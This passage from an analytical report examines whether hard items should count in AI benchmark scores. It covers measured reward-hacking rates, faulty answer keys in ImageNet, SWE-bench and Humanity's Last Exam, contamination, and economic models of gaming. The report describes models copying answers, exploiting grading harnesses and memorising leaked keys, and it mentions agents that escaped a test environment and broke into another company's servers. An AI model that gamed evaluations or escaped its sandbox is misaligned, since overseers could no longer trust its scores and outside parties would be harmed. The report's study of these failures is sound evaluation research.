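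Many real flaws extend beyond one item. A flaw in the harness, for example, can affect every task the harness grades. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, built an automated auditor that searches benchmarks for ways to score without doing the work. They ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks, covering software repair, web browsing and other computer use, and it found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of the ten, the exploit earned a near-perfect score without solving any tasks.

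A near-perfect score has to include the hardest items. Exploits of this kind work equally well at every level of difficulty, so setting 20 hard items aside would leave the other 80 just as exposed. However, the Berkeley auditor was looking for exploits, while an ordinary model working on a task may never find the flaw. The audit therefore shows how much cheating these benchmarks allowed but doesn't show how often it happened.

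Wang and colleagues describe a real case, IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on the software-repair test SWE-bench. The model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from fixes it found in the projects' own history. The copied answers made up about 20% of the whole test, roughly the size of the hard portion in the invented benchmark, but nothing indicates that they were mostly to hard items.

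In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 2,385 records of agents taking 15 benchmarks. An AI judge flagged a record only if the benchmark exposed a shortcut and the resulting score overstated the agent's ability. The agent didn't have to cheat deliberately. In one case, a benchmark gave full credit to an empty submission.

The rates ranged from zero to 67%:

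- On Frontier Science, a set of research questions, the judge flagged 331 of 494 records. Most of these agents had found the paper behind the question and copied from it. The 494 are only the passing runs, out of 960 in all.
- On AutoLab, a benchmark of automated research tasks, it flagged 24 of 36.
- On FrontierSWE, the set of very long programming tasks, it flagged 4 of 42.
- On five other sets of tasks, which included 300 records from one internal software suite, it flagged none.

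FrontierSWE is a hard benchmark, but its gaming rate was about a seventh of Frontier Science's. Shao and colleagues conclude that how a benchmark fails is determined by the available shortcut, "not by task domain or difficulty alone". Their data fit that conclusion but don't properly test it, because they compared whole benchmarks and didn't sort the items within each one by difficulty. Five of their groups, including those from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, consisted of records already selected as suspicious, so the rates for those groups can't serve as estimates for the full benchmarks.

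The way researchers look for cheating can also make it seem more concentrated in hard tasks than it is. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the search on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, began with unusually high scores. METR found hacking in three families of tasks, then examined every run in those families and found many more attempts, including failed ones. A search that starts from unusually high scores will probably catch more cheating on hard tasks, where honest high scores are rare, than on easy tasks, where a high score looks normal.

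### How many points cheating can gain

Cheating distorts the results on hard items more, even when it is spread evenly. Model A in the invented benchmark misses 4 of the 80 standard items and 15 of the 20 hard ones. Suppose it cheats successfully on one item in ten, whether or not it could have solved that item honestly.

The model cheats eight times on the standard items. It would have missed only one in 20 of those items without cheating, so it gains 0.4 points on average. It cheats twice on the hard items but gains an average of 1.5 points, because it would have missed three quarters of them. The hard items therefore account for a fifth of the cheating but about four fifths of the unearned points. If the model cheats twice as often on hard items as on standard ones, roughly as Thaman found, the hard items' share of the unearned points rises to 88%.

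If a flaw in the harness gave model A full marks on every item, its score would rise by 19 points with all items counted but by only 5 with the hard items left out. This is the best argument so far for separating required items from optional hard ones, and it holds even if cheating is no more common on hard items.

Leaving hard items out of the main score limits the gain from cheating when a model already solves nearly all the standard items, but it protects much less when the model solves fewer of them. For example, on a benchmark with 80 standard and 20 hard items, a model that solves 20 standard items and no hard ones could gain 80 percentage points by cheating if all items counted, and 75 if only the standard items did.

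The same reasoning applies to contamination. Suppose a model that has memorised a leaked answer always gets the item right. Under the Rasch model, the increase in its chance of success depends on how hard the item was for it beforehand:

| Model's ability compared with the item's difficulty | Chance without the leak | Gain from the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Two units above | 88% | 12 points |
| Equal | 50% | 50 points |
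| Two units below | 12% | 88 points |

A leaked answer to the hard item in the last row is worth about seven times as much as a leaked answer to the easy item in the first row.

The total effect of contamination also depends on which answers leak and how well models memorise them. When a whole test appears online in one file, easy and hard items leak together. But a model might memorise a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question more easily than a long solution to a difficult problem. If so, contamination would raise scores on the hard items less than one would expect from the table.

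Results on Frontier Science give some idea of how much access to answers raises scores on difficult questions, although the agents mostly looked the answers up during the test. In Shao and colleagues' analysis, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.85 on a scale from zero to one, and the rest averaged 0.40. People who classified 53 runs by hand judged that 38 had copied from a source, 12 had derived the answer, and three had relied on memory without using tools. In that small sample, looking up answers distorted the results much more than memorisation did.

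### Differences between models and over time

Hack rates differ far more between recent models than they did between Thaman's hard and standard tasks. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, announced a public tracker that includes a reward-hacking test. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hack rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, whereas harder tasks only doubled the average rate in Thaman's experiment.

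These results cover one moment and aren't broken down by difficulty. They are also hard to compare with earlier rates, such as the METR finding, cited by Roth and colleagues, that o3 hacked in 30% of RE-Bench runs in 2025. A lower rate here doesn't show that the leading developers have nearly solved the problem, because the two tests offered different tasks and shortcuts. On Thaman's standard tasks, o3's rate was 11.8%, so the choice of test alone can change a model's rate by a factor of two or three.

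Comparing successive models on a fixed set of problems gives a better idea of the trend. Using this approach, Gabor and colleagues found that newer Anthropic reasoning models hacked less than older ones, but they saw no significant trend across all developers. They also warned that hacking may be moving to harder tasks. As models improve, they can solve more of the old problems legitimately, so they gain less by cheating on them. The hacking rate could therefore fall on a fixed benchmark while staying the same on tasks at the edge of a model's ability. Thaman's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 fit this pattern. Neither model hacked on the standard tasks, and their rates on the hard ones were 1.8% and 1.2%.

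A low rate of gaming can still include serious cases. In July 2026, agents taking a very difficult cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into another company's private servers. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues link the episode to the pressure of nearly impossible tasks. Leaving such a benchmark out of a headline score would not prevent this when someone runs it.

One of Roth and colleagues' experiments suggests that hacking can also spread from one item to the next. They had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the shortcut, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. So in a benchmark where agents keep their memory between items, a shortcut learned on a hard item could affect results on easier ones. Running the stress set separately or clearing the agent's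 memory after each item would prevent that.

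## How many of the hardest items are faulty?

An item is faulty if its answer key is wrong, its test rejects correct work, or its wording is ambiguous. A model can do correct work on such an item and get no credit. Faulty items matter for gaming as well as accuracy, since the agents tested by Gabor and colleagues hacked far more often on them. Leaving hard items out of the headline score discards good evidence if most of them are sound. If many are faulty, leaving them all out may make the score more accurate, though deleting only the faulty ones would do that too.

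### How a failure screen collects errors

A model can be marked wrong on an item because the item is too hard for it, or because the answer key is wrong and the model's answer is right. A failure screen, which keeps the items that chosen models are marked wrong on, keeps both kinds. Adding more and better models to the screen removes far more sound items than items with wrong keys, because at least one model will usually get a sound item right.

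Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses this as an identity:

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of all items that have wrong keys, $c$ is the share of wrongly keyed items that the screen keeps, and $f$ is the share of all items that it keeps. The result, $\theta$, is the share of kept items that have wrong keys. It exceeds $\pi$ whenever the screen keeps a larger share of wrongly keyed items than of all items.

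Guo measured these quantities on ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs that each have one official label, such as a breed of dog. Two research teams had already had people recheck the photographs. Guo relied mainly on the newer check, in which annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo counted a label as wrong if none of the boxed objects matched it, and by that standard 11.1% of the labels are wrong. Guo then ran 103 image classifiers. The main group was the 66 that had learned from ImageNet's own training labels, and Guo looked at the photographs that all 66 got wrong.

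| Official label | Photographs | Missed by all 66 classifiers | Share kept by the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | about 5,440 | about 1,120 | 21% |
| Correct | about 43,560 | about 715 | 1.6% |
| All | about 49,000 | 1,833 | 3.7% |

The counts are calculated from Guo's percentages and exclude photographs that the annotators were unsure about. Substituting them into the identity gives 0.111 × 0.206 / 0.0374, or 61%. The screen kept wrongly labelled photographs about 12 times as often as correctly labelled ones, so the share of wrong labels rose from about 11% in the pool to 61% in the hard set.

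A milder screen raises the share of faulty items less. A single older classifier, ResNet-50, was marked wrong on a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of those had wrong labels. Each time a stricter screen halved the number of photographs kept, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5.

Many of the correctly labelled photographs that the strictest screen kept weren't hard in the intended sense either. About 26% of the kept set had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could lose credit for naming one of the others. Only 204 photographs, 11% of the kept set, showed a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier named. Someone building a hard test would want these 204, from the 50,000 screened at the start.

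The exact figures depend on who relabels the photographs. Under the older check, 15.7% of all labels and 69% of those in the kept set are wrong, and the two checks disagree on 14% of the photographs. But under both, the error rate is much higher in the kept set than overall.

Many of the hardest items can be faulty even in a clean benchmark. Only 0.8% of the labels are wrong in CIFAR-10, a test of small images, but some of Guo's strictest screens kept just 13 to 36 images, and about half of those were mislabelled. Guo attributes this to the classifiers almost never missing a correctly labelled image, which leaves few such images for the screen to collect. The same may happen on any benchmark near saturation, because once the best models solve nearly every sound item, a large share of the items they still fail will be faulty.

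### Hard sets that people have published

ImageNet-Hard shows how much error can remain in a finished benchmark. Its makers kept images that the model CLIP couldn't classify in any of 324 zoomed crops, and removed 2,280 with debatable labels. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet, so Guo could compare them with the newer relabelling. For 32% of those with a clear result, none of the answers the benchmark accepts was correct.

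ImageNet-A is a counterexample. It also started from photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects. Guo had one annotator label 200 of these without seeing any model's output. Of the 140 that the annotator could decide, 10% had wrong labels (95% interval 5% to 16%), about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole.

Guo also ran a version of ImageNet-A's screen on ImageNet photographs, without the selection by hand. The share of wrong labels was 24.1%, compared with 6.5% in ImageNet-A. Selection by hand therefore probably removed most of the errors that the original screen had collected. The comparison isn't controlled, because ImageNet-A's photographs came from elsewhere, and the annotator found 60 of the 200 photographs too unclear to judge.

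Wrong labels may also change the ranking less than one would expect. Guo rescored the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, counting an answer as correct only if annotators had found that object in the photograph. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. The best model's accuracy changed little because larger gains and losses mostly cancelled out. It gained credit on 26% of the items it had previously got wrong but lost credit on 13% of those it had previously got right, where it had given the official answer although the object wasn't in the picture. Perhaps it had learned how ImageNet images tend to be labelled as well as what the categories look like.

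### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks have a similar problem, but in their tests rather than their labels. SWE-bench takes real bugs from open-source projects and grades a model's fix with the tests that the project's maintainers wrote for their own fix. Those tests may check for details that the task description leaves out.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks when it made SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 software developers examined 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three reviewers raised a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. It chose the 500 Verified tasks from the rest and kept as many as possible of those that developers expected to take over an hour, which came to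 only 45.

The screening missed many faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company ran its o3 model 64 times on each task and picked out the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on one way of writing the solution. One task asked for better diagrams of Python code, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never gave.
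- In 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the task didn't ask for. One described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The other seven had various other problems.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left only 2.7 points for honest improvement. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable, and the true ceiling is probably somewhat higher.

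OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so there is no rate to compare its 59.4% with. Tests can be too strict even on an easy task, and nobody will notice if most programmers make the choice the tests require. Error rates can also be high when tasks are not selected by whether models fail them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training models, and found tests that rejected a correct fix in 1,091 of them, or 48%.

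In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave two AI models the instructions and tests for every Verified task and asked whether any reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. They counted a task as faulty only if both answers were yes. On 206 tasks whose status was already known, this method flagged 89% of the faulty ones and 4% of the sound ones.

| SWE-bench Verified tasks | Share flagged as faulty |
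|---|---|
| All 500 | 23% |
| Solved by at least 90% of the top 30 submissions | 5% |
| Solved by none of the top 30 submissions | 85% |
| Developers expected under 15 minutes' work | 13% |
| Developers expected 15 minutes to an hour | 25% |
| Developers expected over an hour | 58% |

The tasks that every top submission failed were 17 times as likely to be flagged as the ones that nearly all of them solved.

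An AI judge might call a task faulty just because it's hard, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran the code. They had a model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed, and 61% passed. Looser tests will also let some wrong solutions through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed, and most of those passes came from five tasks.

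Among the tasks that no top submission had solved, loosening the tests allowed 545 of 745 solutions to flagged tasks to pass, but none of the 30 solutions to tasks that neither judge had flagged. Thirty solutions is a small sample, but the difference suggests that the judges could distinguish faulty tasks from merely difficult ones.

The share of faulty tasks in a stress set can depend on whether developers' estimates or models' failures define "hard". Suppose a benchmark maker set aside the 45 tasks that developers expected to take over an hour. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 26 of these, so most of the stress set would be suspect. The remaining 455 tasks would still include 91 flagged ones, so the share of flagged tasks in the headline score would fall only from 23% to 20%. Setting aside the tasks that the best models fail would lower that share more, but the stress set could then consist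 largely of faulty tasks.

Faulty tasks may affect the ranking here more than wrong labels did on ImageNet-Hard. If every rescued solution counted, 28 of the top 30 submissions would change rank, some by as many as ten places. That is an upper limit, since some rescued solutions are wrong. Scores were also close, with only 43 tasks separating first place from thirtieth.

### What a remembered answer is worth

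Honest work gets little or no credit on a faulty item, but a model that has memorized the official answer gets full credit. OpenAI first noticed this in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, which involved Django, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the instructions did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. The model seems to have learned this from public material about the project.

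Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on a benchmark of 500. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's example doesn't show that memory accounts for all 31, because a model can sometimes guess which name or format a maintainer would choose. But contamination on tasks like these could raise a score by as much as half a year of apparent progress.

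A leaked answer barely raises an able model's chance of passing a sound item that it finds easy. But if the item's answer key is wrong, the leak raises that chance by almost 100 percentage points, because without it the model would give the right answer and be marked wrong.

The invented benchmark shows how faulty items can affect a ranking. Suppose 12 of its 20 hard items are faulty and no model can pass them honestly. One model solves every sound item without cheating. Model A solves its usual 76 standard items, and its developer has trained it on the official answers to all 20 hard ones.

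| | All 100 items | Hard items left out | Only the 12 faulty items deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model that solves every sound item | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Model A, trained on the hard answers | 96% | 95% | 95.5% |

When every item counts, the contaminated model outscores an honest model that has the highest score possible without contamination. Leaving out the hard items puts the honest model ahead. Deleting only the faulty items also does this and keeps eight sound, hard items in the score, but the benchmark maker has to find the faulty items first.

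Wrong answer keys can help detect contamination, because a model that keeps agreeing with them may have seen them before. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) compared six reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the wrong keys they had detected in tests of preference between answers, compared with 38% for its peers. Either contamination or tuning to the benchmark without leaked answers would explain the gap, and Land and Bikel didn't have the training data to check. Benchmark makers could keep this check by running a few items with known errors and leaving them out of the score.

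### Telling a wrong key from a hard question

Comparing many models' results on an item can help separate faulty items from hard ones. The strongest models succeed most often on a hard item if its answer key is correct. If the key is wrong, they may do worse than weak models because they are more likely to reach the true answer, which the key marks as wrong.

Land and Bikel used this difference to search 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, with answers from 114 models. Their formula extends the Rasch model:

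$$P(\text{match}) = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

$\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. $a$ sets how quickly the chance of matching the key (the official answer) changes with ability, $c$ allows for guessing, and $d$ is the chance that an extremely able model would match the key. ($c$ and $\theta$ mean different things in Guo's identity.) The researchers fitted each item twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the fit with $d = 0$ is better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, which makes the key suspect.

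A strong AI model weighed other models' arguments about the 200 most suspicious items and judged that, excluding matters of opinion, 95% had wrong answer keys. Its verdicts may share those models' mistakes. The formula also can't distinguish a wrong key from a question on which the best models all choose the same tempting wrong answer, since both produce the same pattern.

A strict failure screen makes this kind of check much harder. Land and Bikel had to remove items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because such items have no pattern to fit. If every model fails an item, an expert in the subject has to examine it, or someone has to test whether a solution marked as failing actually works.

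### SWE-bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July. Several people have now audited Pro, and their figures differ mainly because they count different things:

- OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives 27.4% of tasks as broken according to an automated review and 34.1% according to engineers. The company's overall estimate is about 30%.
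- Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 35% for tests that would reject some correct fix.
- *One to More, More to One* (2026), which needed a clean test for coding agents, excluded 113 tasks, or 15.5%. It removed only tasks for which an auditor had released specific evidence.
- A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.
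- Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66%. For 223 of these, the only specific change was to grading files, and many of those changes would not have affected a correct solution. In 141 tasks, or 19%, the main problem was a requirement that the instructions didn't state.

None of these figures directly measures whether Pro's hardest tasks are the most faulty. The effect of repairs is more informative. Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions for one group of 27 tasks. For 18 of these, every set-up they had tried on the original version had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15. One task involved listing the applications on a Mac. Its tests required the name "Sample", but nothing in the instructions indicated that models should drop the ending from "Sample.app". Once the instructions mentioned the ending, all five systems solved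 the task.

Pro also shows that faulty tasks don't always lower scores. By July, the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it failed about 144. OpenAI's automated review counted 200 broken tasks, so if both figures are right, the model passed at least 56 of them. Some tests accepted incomplete work, which was the engineers' main complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark. On other tasks, a model may have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered it or looked it up. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

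Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Guo lists it among the benchmarks whose makers required current models to fail every item, so it should be prone to errors. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question. The experts accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't resolve the remaining 689. In one medical question, a patient had complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The answer key placed the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem, so a model that correctly answered "midbrain" got no credit.

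The 1,143 revisions overstate the number of scoring errors, because some affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count toward a model's score. The models' results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on text questions whose wording or answer the experts had changed, and 9.95 points on the full set of text questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 9.95 / 38.0, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation for the other models gives 24% to 29%. These estimates exclude any errors in questions the experts couldn't settle. Zhai and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong.

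GPT-5.2 scored 14% on these questions before the corrections and 52% afterwards. Its score on the rest of the text questions works out at about 40%, so the corrected questions were easier for it than the others. Screening for questions that models fail would produce this result, because a question with a wrong key can pass the screen without being hard. But the experts also consulted AI models' answers while making the corrections, which may have made the new keys more likely to match what models tend to say.

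### Fairness to the models used for screening

If a developer's model is used as a failure screen for a stress set, it may also get an unfairly low score on that set. The 2021 experiments in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* used 18 language models in turn to filter four datasets, and almost every model dropped several places in the ranking when its own base model was the filter.

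Rankings became less stable as the filters got stronger. On the MNLI dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest filter, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. With the models so close together, a few items could change the order. The filters also tended to keep items on which the original human annotators had disagreed. The researchers couldn't tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Guo's relabelled photographs later helped to answer that question for images.

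Those were small models by current standards, and a benchmark maker can now screen with several developers' models at once. Dan and colleagues did so for the Hard split of SWE-Bench Pro V2. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it, so no single family could decide the selection. Experts removed three of the 54 candidates, and reviewers later edited the instructions for 39 of the remaining 51. Each task was solved in at least one of the researchers' runs, so none is impossible.

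Some unfairness may remain. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were level on the other 591 tasks, but on the Hard split Astra solved 46 and Gemini 30. If Gemini's own failures helped to choose the Hard tasks, part of that gap comes from the selection, because tasks it failed through bad luck would be more likely to enter the set than tasks it passed through good luck. Gemini may well also be weaker on difficult work.

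Testing models that took no part in the screening avoids this problem. Guo tested 36 other classifiers on the 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the original 66 got wrong. They scored 22%, and about half of their errors were on photographs with wrong labels. Guo then kept only the photographs that, according to both relabellings, showed the labelled object and nothing else from ImageNet's categories. Only 444 of the 5,735 remained, and the same classifiers scored 44% on them, so these photographs were still hard.

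## What happens to effort and gaming when part of a test stops counting?

Existing rates of cheating and error were measured on benchmarks whose scoring rules developers already knew. A new rule would also change what developers work on. Suppose a developer is preparing for the invented benchmark of 80 standard and 20 hard items. One unit of engineering effort can gain 0.8 of a standard item through tuning, one hard item through honest work on difficult problems, or two hard items through gaming.

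| One unit of effort spent on | Items won | Headline gain with all 100 counted | Headline gain with hard items left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning to the standard items | 0.8 standard | 0.8 points | 1 point |
| Honest work on hard items | 1 hard | 1 point | 0 |
| Gaming the hard items | 2 hard | 2 points | 0 |

Gaming the hard items raises the score most for the same effort when every item counts. If the hard items are left out, only tuning raises the score, and it does so slightly more than before because each standard item is now worth one eightieth of the total. Model A misses four standard items, so five units of tuning would take it from 95% to 100%. No effort goes to honest work on the hard items under either rule. Leaving them out stops the gaming, but the effort shifts to the standard items rather than to the ability that the hard items were supposed to measure.

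Some of that tuning may improve the model on standard problems in general, and some may overfit it to the 80 items, which is also gaming.

The result also depends on how often graders catch gaming. If they detect a gamed item with probability $p$ and score it zero, as Cognition did with flagged runs on FrontierCode 1.1, a unit of effort spent on gaming gains $2(1-p)$ hard items on average. Gaming beats honest work only when $p$ is below one half. If graders catch 60% of gamed items, gaming gains 0.8 points and honest work gains 1. The developer then does best by working honestly on hard problems, and leaving the hard items out of the score would remove a useful incentive.

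Suppose developers also gain sales worth $v$ points of headline score for each hard problem their model can honestly solve, and none from gaming or tuning. If hard items count and there is no detection, honest work is worth $1+v$ and gaming is worth 2. If hard items don't count, honest work is worth $v$ and tuning is worth 1. Under both rules, honest work is worth more than the alternative if $v$ is above 1 and less if $v$ is below 1, so changing the rule doesn't affect how much honest work gets done. With 60% detection, the rule does matter, because honest work is then always the better choice if hard items count, but if they don't, it is better only when $v$ is above 1.

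This assumes that a unit of effort improves only one kind of item. If each unit of honest work on hard problems also gained at least 0.8 of a standard item, it would raise the score at least as much as tuning does, even with the hard items left out of the score. The more the skills overlap, the less a developer neglects by working only on the items that count.

### Paying for one task out of several

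Economists call this a multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who divides attention between several tasks. In a simple version, the worker cares only about the total attention they spend, and the employer can measure the results of one task but not the other. Any bonus on the measured task then draws all of the worker's attention to it, so an employer who needs both tasks done may do best by paying no bonus.

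Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to incentives. The explanation assumes that workers will do a reasonable amount without a bonus. One of their examples was the proposal to tie teachers' pay to test scores, which might lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

Leaving the hard items out of a benchmark's score is like removing the bonus for one task and raising it for another. In the 80-and-20 example, each remaining item counts for a quarter more. This creates the imbalance that a fixed wage is meant to avoid. The equivalent of a fixed wage would be for customers, investors and journalists to care less about the headline score, but a benchmark's maker can do little to bring that about.

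The multitask argument is about neglect. Deciding what to do with a measure that developers can fake requires a separate line of theory.

### How much weight a gameable measure deserves

Removing the hard items is an extreme choice, since a benchmark's maker could keep them and give them less weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out the best weight for a measure that people can manipulate. In their model, the measured result is

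$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

For a benchmark, $\eta$ is the model's true ability, $\gamma$ is its developer's skill at gaming, and $m$ is how easy the measure is to game. The weight the reader puts on the result when estimating ability is $\beta$. A heavier weight gives the developer more reason to game, so the distortion grows in proportion to $\beta$.

Suppose skill at gaming is unrelated to ability, and the reader corrects for the average amount of gaming. The expected squared error of the reader's estimate, as a share of the variance in ability, is then

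$$(1-\beta)^2 + k^2\beta^4$$

The first term is the error from giving the result too little weight, and the second is the noise from gaming. $k$ combines how easy the measure is to game with how much developers differ in their skill at gaming, relative to how much their models differ in ability. A reader who ignores the result sets $\beta$ to zero and has an error of 1.

| $k$ | Error at full weight ($\beta = 1$) | Best weight | Error at the best weight |
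|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

If nobody gamed the test, it would be right to give its result full weight. When $k$ is 1, trusting the result fully is no better than ignoring it, and when $k$ is higher, it is worse. This supports leaving out a very gameable measure if the only alternative is to take it at face value.

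But a smaller weight beats both. The best weight approaches zero as $k$ grows but never reaches it, because a very small weight gives developers little to gain from gaming, so the result still mostly reflects ability.

Readers may find it hard to stick to the best weight. When $k$ is 1, readers who keep re-estimating the weight from gamed results settle at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. To use the best weight, 0.59, they must promise to rely on the results less than the data would later justify. Frankel and Kartik point out that many competing decision-makers can't make such a promise, because each one gains by using the data fully. Readers of an AI benchmark are in much the same position.

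In this model, gaming does harm only because developers differ in how well they do it. If gaming added five points to every developer's score, the ranking would stay the same and readers could subtract five points from each score.

The model assumes that gaming only distorts results, and changing that assumption in either of two ways can reverse the advice that follows from it. First, the benchmark's maker may also want to encourage effort. Frankel and Kartik note that someone who values higher results for their own sake will want a heavier weight than accuracy alone would justify. This would apply to a benchmark meant to push developers towards harder problems. Second, skill at gaming may be part of what the reader wants to know about, as when a student's skill at preparing for exams also predicts university grades. With $m$ set to 1, once that skill makes up more than about 38% of what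 the reader wants to predict, the best weight is higher than the one readers settle on.

The advice also assumes that gaming decreases as the weight falls, which is probably not true of reward hacking during a test. If the amount of gaming is fixed, the best weight is $1/(1+k^2)$. For $k = 2$, that gives a weight of 0.2 and an error of 0.8, compared with a weight of 0.42 and an error of 0.46 when gaming responds to the weight. A lower weight still limits the damage from reward hacking, even if it doesn't reduce the amount of hacking.

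### Two measures and a published breakdown

A benchmark with standard and hard items has at least two measures, and its maker controls the score but not how readers use it. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) models this arrangement with three players. A sender (here, the developer) can distort several measures at some loss to itself. An intermediary (the benchmark's maker) combines them into one score. A receiver (the reader) sees only that score and makes a decision.

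Ball finds that the most accurate score usually gives some measures less weight than the data would justify, to discourage distortion, and gives others more. If the errors in the measures are unrelated, every measure keeps a positive weight, which is lower when the measure is less accurate or when senders differ more in how easily they can distort it. If the errors are related, a weight can be negative, so zero might be the right weight for some measures.

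The table assumes two measures that are equally accurate before any gaming and have unrelated errors. For each of three cases, it gives the share of the variance in ability that the reader can't explain, calculated by solving Ball's equations.

| Spread in senders' ability to distort the second measure (first measure = 1) | Reader sees both measures | Reader sees only the best combined score | Second measure dropped |
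|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 0.377 | 0.376 | 0.547 |
| 10 | 0.458 | 0.455 | 0.547 |

Dropping the second measure is the worst choice in every row, even at a spread of 10, where senders differ ten times as much in their ability to distort it. At that spread, the best combined score still gives the second measure a weight of 0.13, compared with 0.42 for the first.

The table is also relevant to whether to publish a stress set. A combined score discourages distortion only because readers can't separate it into its component measures. If readers can see both measures, they will choose their own weights, and developers will respond to those instead of the official formula. But in these three cases, showing both measures reduces accuracy very little. Under Ball's assumptions, publishing a gameable result is much better than having no result.

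Ball assumes that the two measures are equally accurate. If the second has many faulty items, it is less accurate and deserves less weight. An item that no model can pass honestly deserves no weight. Ball also models only distortion, so the analysis leaves out any loss of honest work when a measure is removed.

Ball cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues that gives some support to the general approach, though its subjects were people rather than AI developers. In the experiment, a decision rule that accounted for manipulation outperformed one that did not.

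### The evaluation game

Truong, Wang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI benchmarks in *Strategic Evaluation*. They set cheating aside and assume that developers really improve at whatever the benchmark measures. They are concerned about the abilities it doesn't measure.

The game has an evaluator and a developer. A "task" can be a single question or a whole set of questions, and each task $f$ gives a model $\theta$ a score $f(\theta)$. Each task also has a social relevance $\mu(f)$, which could be the chance that users need it. The evaluator wants the model to do well on everything that matters:

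$$u_E(\theta) = \sum_f f(\theta)\,\mu(f)$$

The evaluator knows only some of the tasks, and the developer may know others. Play has three steps:

1. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a method of choosing tasks, which may be random.
2. The developer sees both and chooses a model.
3. Any random draw takes place, and the developer receives the published score as its reward.

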